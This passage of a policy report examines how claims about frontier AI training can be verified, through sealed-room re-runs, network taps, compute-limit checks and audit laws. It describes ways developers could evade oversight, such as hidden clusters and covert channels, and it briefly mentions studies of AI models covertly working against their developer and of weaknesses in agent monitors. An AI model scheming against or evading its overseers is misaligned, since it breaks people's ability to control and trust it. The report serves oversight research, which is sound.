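7. At least three separate computer systems in the room check the traffic against the digests and re-run the request. The prover trusts one of them, the verifier another, and a third party the last.
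8. If all of them agree, the room releases a minimal verdict, by default just the digests that passed.

The systems in the room need powerful chips to run a large model, and those chips might be sabotaged too. Each party therefore uses a small, simple computer that it trusts to send the inputs to a fast chip that it doesn't. The fast chip never receives the prover's claimed answer, so it has to do the calculation correctly to return a matching one.

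With a record of the original setup, the computers in the room can imitate the original rounding. Cankaya has demonstrated this for a 4-billion-parameter model, though his software isn't yet efficient.

Training is harder to capture than a single request because GPUs exchange huge amounts of data over internal networks, and nobody has shown that taps can handle this traffic cheaply at scale. The alternative is to place the taps around the entire cluster. If the storage is outside that boundary, the taps would record the training data going in and the checkpoints coming out. To verify a checkpoint, the sealed room might then have to replay every training step since the previous one.

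### What the taps depend on

The system relies heavily on guards and inspectors to make sure that no cable bypasses the taps, watch everyone who enters, and check for radio or sound signals that could carry data out. Cankaya doesn't think they can block every hidden channel, and he aims to keep leaks from the AI machines below a few thousand bits per second. The sealed room needs much stricter protection because the verifier's own equipment handles the prover's secrets there.

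Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% of the price of the machines it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install. Nobody has built the complete system. Banks, telephone companies and governments already use network taps, so that part of the plan is realistic. Other parts still need development, including a fixed-function device that strips hidden messages from network traffic at full speed. Cankaya calls the paper a working draft and asks experts to point out its mistakes.

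### Fault or cheating?

When a re-run doesn't match the record, the prover may have cheated, but a cosmic ray may also have flipped a bit, or the checking software may have a bug. Cheating becomes safer if the verifier accepts "malfunction" as an excuse every time, but the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation.

Hardware faults would cause some mismatches even in an honest training run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that training a 405-billion-parameter model takes about 10 million GPU-hours and produces 100 to 1,000 silent data corruptions, in which a chip gives a wrong result without reporting an error. If each corruption affected a different step, a verifier who replayed 1% of the steps would find between one and ten innocent mismatches.

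Repeating the calculation would show that the recorded result was wrong, but not why. Cankaya suggests testing the system beforehand to learn what ordinary faults look like, and agreeing on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations, but leaves the details open. The verifier could also cheat by using fake faults. Its computer in the sealed room could deliberately disagree with the others, and each false alarm could signal one bit of secret information. Both sides would therefore need to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

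### Checking one compute limit three ways

Suppose a developer claims it trained a model with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Regulators currently rely on developers to report the number of operations themselves.

| | Zero-knowledge design | FlexHEG | Network taps |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it checks the limit | A running total in the proofs, plus a count of messages between machines | Guarantee processors record the work and sign a joint total | A sealed room re-runs samples and compares the declared work with the machines' capacity |
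| What the verifier must trust | The cryptography, the proof program and the network device | The enclosures, the processors and the factories that made them | The guards, simple optical parts and its own computer in the room |
| Cost or time | About 2–10% more for training, plus about 36 months of development (estimates) | Several years of development | Under 10% of the hardware's price (target) |
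| Tests so far | Deterministic arithmetic on a 7-billion-parameter model | Related security features in commercial chips | Separate parts, but no complete system |

A compute limit is one of the easier claims to check. A developer who wanted to hide extra computing could train a larger model than declared, use more data or run more steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues show that each of these leaves obvious traces. If the trainer used *a* times as much data as it declared, *q* random checks would find undeclared data with probability

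1 − *a*^(−*q*)

If a developer trains on twice the data it declared, seven checks give an auditor a 99% chance of detecting the excess. If the excess is only 10%, the auditor needs 49 checks for the same chance. Checking a compute limit this way would cost an estimated $15,000–25,000 for a $100 million run.

Extra steps would show up in the network traffic, because the machines exchange messages at every step. Steps that an honest developer discarded after a rollback would show up too, so the rules would have to specify whether discarded steps count toward the limit.

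FlexHEGs would verify training most directly, since their processors record the work as it happens, but they are also the hardest to build and to trust. A simpler version might be enough for a regulator that accepts commercial chips. The taps look more promising for rival states because they need no mutually trusted processor, but they would need the most people on site. Cankaya thinks a compute total reveals too little to expose secret AI development, so he wants to record individual workloads.

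### Runs on undeclared machines

All three methods cover only the machines they are attached to. A developer could keep one cluster under perfect supervision and train a second model in a building the verifier doesn't know about, and every proof, signature and verdict from the supervised cluster would still be valid.

The developer could also divide one model's training between the two sites. It might train the model in secret first, then declare the result as the "starting parameters" of a small, honest run. The verifier therefore has to check where the starting parameters came from, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues haven't yet fully worked out in their design. The developer could instead copy a finished checkpoint out of the supervised site and continue training elsewhere, unless the hardware kept the model encrypted. It could also use hidden machines to generate synthetic training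 data for the declared run, and the counters on the declared machines wouldn't record that computation.

Hidden work on declared machines is easier to rule out. A verifier can fill a machine's memory with random numbers and ask for some of them at unpredictable positions. If a secret model were taking up some of that memory, the machine would have to fetch the missing numbers from somewhere else and would respond too slowly. Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory of a whole group of machines would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks hours. To his knowledge, no one has yet demonstrated that response times over a network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

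To find undeclared machines, Petrie and colleagues propose that an international body register all powerful AI chips and monitor the factories that make them. They would also use inspections, rewards for whistleblowers, financial investigations and espionage. Even then, they expect some computing power to escape supervision, and a state that makes its own chips could start producing unregistered ones.

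The amount of hardware to look for is fairly small. About 5,000 Nvidia H200 chips, running at 40% of their rated speed, could perform 10²⁵ operations in two months. That is 2.5% of the 200,000 GPUs in Cankaya's example of a large operator. A developer with more time could use fewer chips.

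## Who has to keep these records, and who may see them?

The main laws on frontier AI in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois don't require a provenance record detailed enough to replay part of a training run. They mostly require written descriptions of safety policies, tests and, in Europe, training. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the earlier laws generally have developers assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them, while Illinois adds independent audits. Until those audits start in 2028, outsiders usually need the developer's agreement to see internal records.

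### The European file

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. The documentation must cover the training methods and main design choices, the computing resources used, the test results, and the type and origin of the data, including how the provider cleaned and filtered them. This is the most detailed description of training that any of the four laws requires, but the Act doesn't require saved checkpoints, the order of the batches or digests of the filtered files.

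The EU's AI Office and national authorities can request this documentation. The European Commission can also demand access to the model, including its source code. The public gets only a summary of the training content. Developers of free, open-source models don't have to write the technical documentation unless their models pose systemic risk.

A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can comply with the Act. Developers who sign it agree to keep each version of the documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market. An investigator could still read the description of a 2026 model in 2035, but the developer might have deleted the underlying logs long before then.

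### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a *frontier AI framework* explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model. Developers can redact trade secrets and other sensitive details, but must keep the unredacted information for five years. This retention rule covers the full text of the published documents but not training logs or test transcripts.

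*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, describes the reasoning behind the law. Because companies have most of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while government bodies gain powers to check their claims. According to the report, California still has to decide, among other things, which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how to sort through reports of AI incidents.

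Developers have to follow the frameworks they publish, so the detail in a framework affects which records they must keep. An auditor has little to check if a company commits only to testing for dangerous capabilities, but a company that commits to saving complete transcripts of those tests for five years has to save them. California could therefore get better records by pressing for more detailed frameworks, without a new law.

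New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*, an earlier version required developers to keep their testing records and unredacted safety protocol for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. The amending bill, published as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced the article of the law containing this requirement, so the duty to keep testing records may not have survived.

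The amendment also brought New York's law closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the heaviest duties now apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as in SB 53, and that the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new state office and renew it every two years. The office decides what information the statement must contain, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*.

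### The Illinois audits

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an annual independent audit. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies this requirement to developers with revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Pre-training the largest K2-Horizon model took about one-fiftieth of that many operations. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the definition leaves unclear how to treat steps that a developer discarded after a rollback. A company near the threshold would need good records of its computing to know whether the law applied.

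From January 1, 2028, each of these developers has to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and disclosure, including the requirement to follow its own framework. The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for this work, including unredacted versions of anything the developer published. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

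The auditor's signed report must cover the audit's methods, the kinds of information reviewed, conflicts of interest, the developer's internal controls, and any material deviations from the rules. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. Within 30 days of receiving the report, it must publish a redacted copy and send one to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

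The state may never see the full report because, as DLA Piper (2026) points out, the Act gives no state body an explicit right to an unredacted copy. The developer chooses what to redact, within legal limits, and must describe and justify the redactions. However, the Act exempts unredacted audit reports held by the agency or attorney general from public-records requests, so the legislature evidently expected that officials might sometimes obtain them.

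The auditor is also limited by what the company has saved. For example, a company might promise in its framework to test whether a model helps with biological weapons, but keep only a summary of the results. The auditor can ask for the test transcripts, but can't recover them if the company has deleted them. The auditor could report the poor records as a weakness in the company's internal controls, which might push the company to keep more the following year.

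The Act does give companies some reason to keep evidence. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. A company accused of misleading the public could use its test logs to show what it knew at the time.

### Who is qualified to audit?

Illinois requires auditors to have experience working with specialists in frontier-model safety, but few organizations have such specialists. California has started by trying to build up the profession through two new laws, described in Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026). SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to set standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a public register and bars anyone not on it from offering AI audits. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors.

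Illinois requires annual audits but sets few auditing standards. If its auditors adopted the standards of California, which doesn't require annual audits, their reports would be easier to compare.

The pool of experts is small, and people move between auditors, policy groups and developers. For example, since working on the Carnegie report, one member of its writing group has joined Anthropic and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. Auditors may judge a company more gently if they hope to work there, though these two moves aren't evidence of bias. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends waiting periods for people who move in either direction.

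### Four levels of assurance

Two audits of the same company can justify very different amounts of confidence, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (Miles Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

At AAL-1, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. The paper calls this the peak of current practice and recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and look at the risks of the company as a whole. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At AAL-3, auditors make even fewer assumptions and examine the full range of relevant systems and internal processes. At AAL-4, auditors check continuously and can rule out any deception serious enough to matter.

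Suppose a company says it tested its newest model for dangerous cyber skills before release. An AAL-1 auditor might read the results and repeat some tests on the version the company provides. An AAL-2 auditor might also interview the testers and compare the results with internal logs. To reach AAL-4, the auditor would have to show that the logs were complete and genuine, that the tested model was the one on sale, and that the company hadn't hidden a more capable one.

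Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organizationally feasible. For training claims, AAL-4 would probably need a combination of methods, because each covers a different kind of deception. The company would have to commit to its records during the run, and the auditor would replay steps chosen afterward. Hardware or network taps outside the company's control would have to confirm what the machines did, and someone would have to search for undeclared machines. A signed attestation alone wouldn't be enough. For frontier models, these methods are still prototypes or proposals.

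The paper also recommends that audit results expire when the facts behind them change. A company can update a model within days of an audit, so an annual report like the one in Illinois could be out of date for most of the year. The auditor could reduce this problem by recording the digest of the model it examined.

Several of the paper's co-authors work for organizations that assess AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would benefit if companies bought more audits. But they know from experience how much access companies give, and their judgment that the top two levels aren't yet possible does little to sell audits.

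### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists its four layers of oversight. Each company is supposed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee that receives both sets of findings. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but didn't sign.

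The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. It doesn't specify a common auditor or a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, and none of its four layers requires companies to preserve records. A company could keep the commitment by hiring an evaluator for a six-week review or by giving an evaluator permanent access to its systems. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could later cover records.

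### From a pledge to a pilot

Two weeks before the accord, Anthropic had pledged to host independent evaluators with employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on September 12 that his company would do the same.

OpenAI had already tried a version of this from July 21 to August 11, when METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent it one researcher. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and speak with some technical staff, always with an escort and on OpenAI's devices. They found several weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups haven't verified this.

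OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. They also let OpenAI redact sensitive information and gave up the right to disclose those redactions on their own. The pilot produced useful findings, but readers can't compare the summary with the full report. Similarly, for METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers shared their most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning, then approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

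On November 16, OpenAI announced four more assessments in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months, with a team of six |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR proposed |
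| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's assessment comes closest to checking a training record. METR can sample from checkpoints of the run, read the model's training and test attempts, and see what OpenAI's monitors flagged. It also sets its own priorities within the agreed limits, so it can look for bad behavior that OpenAI missed. It couldn't tell from these materials alone whether OpenAI had supplied every relevant file, which was also a problem in the Hugging Face investigation.

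Apollo's terms deal with publication in more detail. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't request a removal just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. These terms leave OpenAI with considerable control, but they let readers know when something is missing, which the summer pilot didn't.

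### Is this employee-level access?

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes researchers who think OpenAI's program falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

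Slack messages can be important evidence because the reason for a change during a run may be recorded nowhere else. But they also contain personal matters and unrelated business plans, so a company has legitimate reasons to restrict access. OpenAI could let assessors search only the channels where engineers discussed a particular run.

OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak with people who aren't on the approved list. One of its managers said the assessors would get deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

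Both sides may be right. The access goes beyond what an ordinary outside tester gets, but an employee can usually follow a problem from one team to another without first agreeing on a scope. thezvi also objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The Illinois audits are meant to check this, but not until 2028.

### Who pays the auditor?

A company that pays its own auditor can hire a more lenient one next year. The usual cautionary example is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books and collapsed after the fraud came out. Transparency Coalition uses this case to argue that auditors put their reputations at stake, but the risk to Andersen's reputation didn't prevent a disastrous audit.

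Illinois lets a developer pay its auditor but bans fees that depend on the audit's result, and neither side can have a financial interest in the other. These rules don't stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that make this harder, and forms of payment that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. For example, all large developers could pay into a fund, and a public body could assign the auditors.

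An evaluator's independence also depends on what it might gain later. thezvi relays a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may still do excellent work for OpenAI's researchers, but its assessment is closer to consulting than to an audit.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI and the researchers disagree about the reason.

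In a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI says its investigation confirmed that the three researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. The company says their misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organization, and that it fired nobody for raising safety concerns.

The researchers call these reasons a pretext and say that OpenAI punished them for speaking openly about safety or working with outside researchers. Balesni wrote that he had never shared OpenAI's intellectual property, and that the company told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organizations. In an open letter, the three urged OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators and warned that their dismissal was discouraging former colleagues from speaking up. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations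 and remained committed to outside evaluation.

The public statements don't establish who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing the same sensitive information, and the researchers can't easily disprove an accusation whose details are secret. Whoever is right, employees who aren't sure what they can safely tell an evaluator will probably say less. A written rule that lists what they can share, and protects them when they follow it, would help honest employees and make real leaks easier to identify.

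All three later criticized the November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Starting in 2027, the Illinois law will protect employees who report safety concerns and give them confidential ways to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

### Should the law require the records themselves?

Many of these records have to be created during the run, which is a good reason to make them mandatory. METR couldn't get exact times for most of the agents' actions in the Hugging Face case, and an auditor in 2028 will have the same problem with a run from 2026. Voluntary access also depends on the company's goodwill, which can weaken when the evidence is embarrassing. A legal duty would protect careful developers from competitors who save time by recording less.

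Cost is a serious objection to a law that requires keeping every record. Keeping all 1,800 full checkpoints from the largest K2-Horizon model for five years would cost about $11 million at $20 per terabyte per month. That could be more than the cost of pre-training itself, which would have been about $4.3 million at $3 per chip-hour, using the earlier estimate of a thousand chips for two months. Keeping one checkpoint per 5,000 steps would cut the storage cost to about $560,000, and most other records take up very little space. A sensible law would require digests, settings, approvals and logs for the whole run, but only a small share of the checkpoints.

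CNA reports that companies also fear evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. A complete training record would be especially valuable because it amounts to a recipe for the model. But a law can require a company to keep a record without requiring it to hand over a copy. The company could give the regulator a digest when the run ends and show the files to an auditor on its own premises, as the Illinois law already allows. This wouldn't work between rival states, and it leaves some risk of theft even within one country.

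A developer's records can be used against it in court, for instance by authors who want to know whether it trained on their books. The developer may therefore prefer not to keep them. This risk makes a legal duty to keep records more burdensome, but it also makes developers less likely to keep good records without one.

The most difficult objection is that the paperwork might prove little. A developer can write a vague framework, follow it perfectly and pass the audit. It can also keep tidy logs of one run while training another model elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise. More forms wouldn't solve this, but raw records are harder to fake consistently than a summary. If a developer claims it tested a model for three weeks, an auditor can compare the transcripts, the computing bills and the staff's messages. For this to work, the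 auditor must be allowed to choose which records to compare.

A detailed list of required records might also become outdated. The Carnegie report describes a more general dilemma, in which acting too early can lock in ineffective rules, while waiting can leave people exposed to serious risks. A regulator could update such a list more quickly than a legislature. New York's new office will have the power to make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and California's working groups will set standards for auditors. Either could begin with evaluation records, which are much smaller than training records and which outsiders already know how to check.
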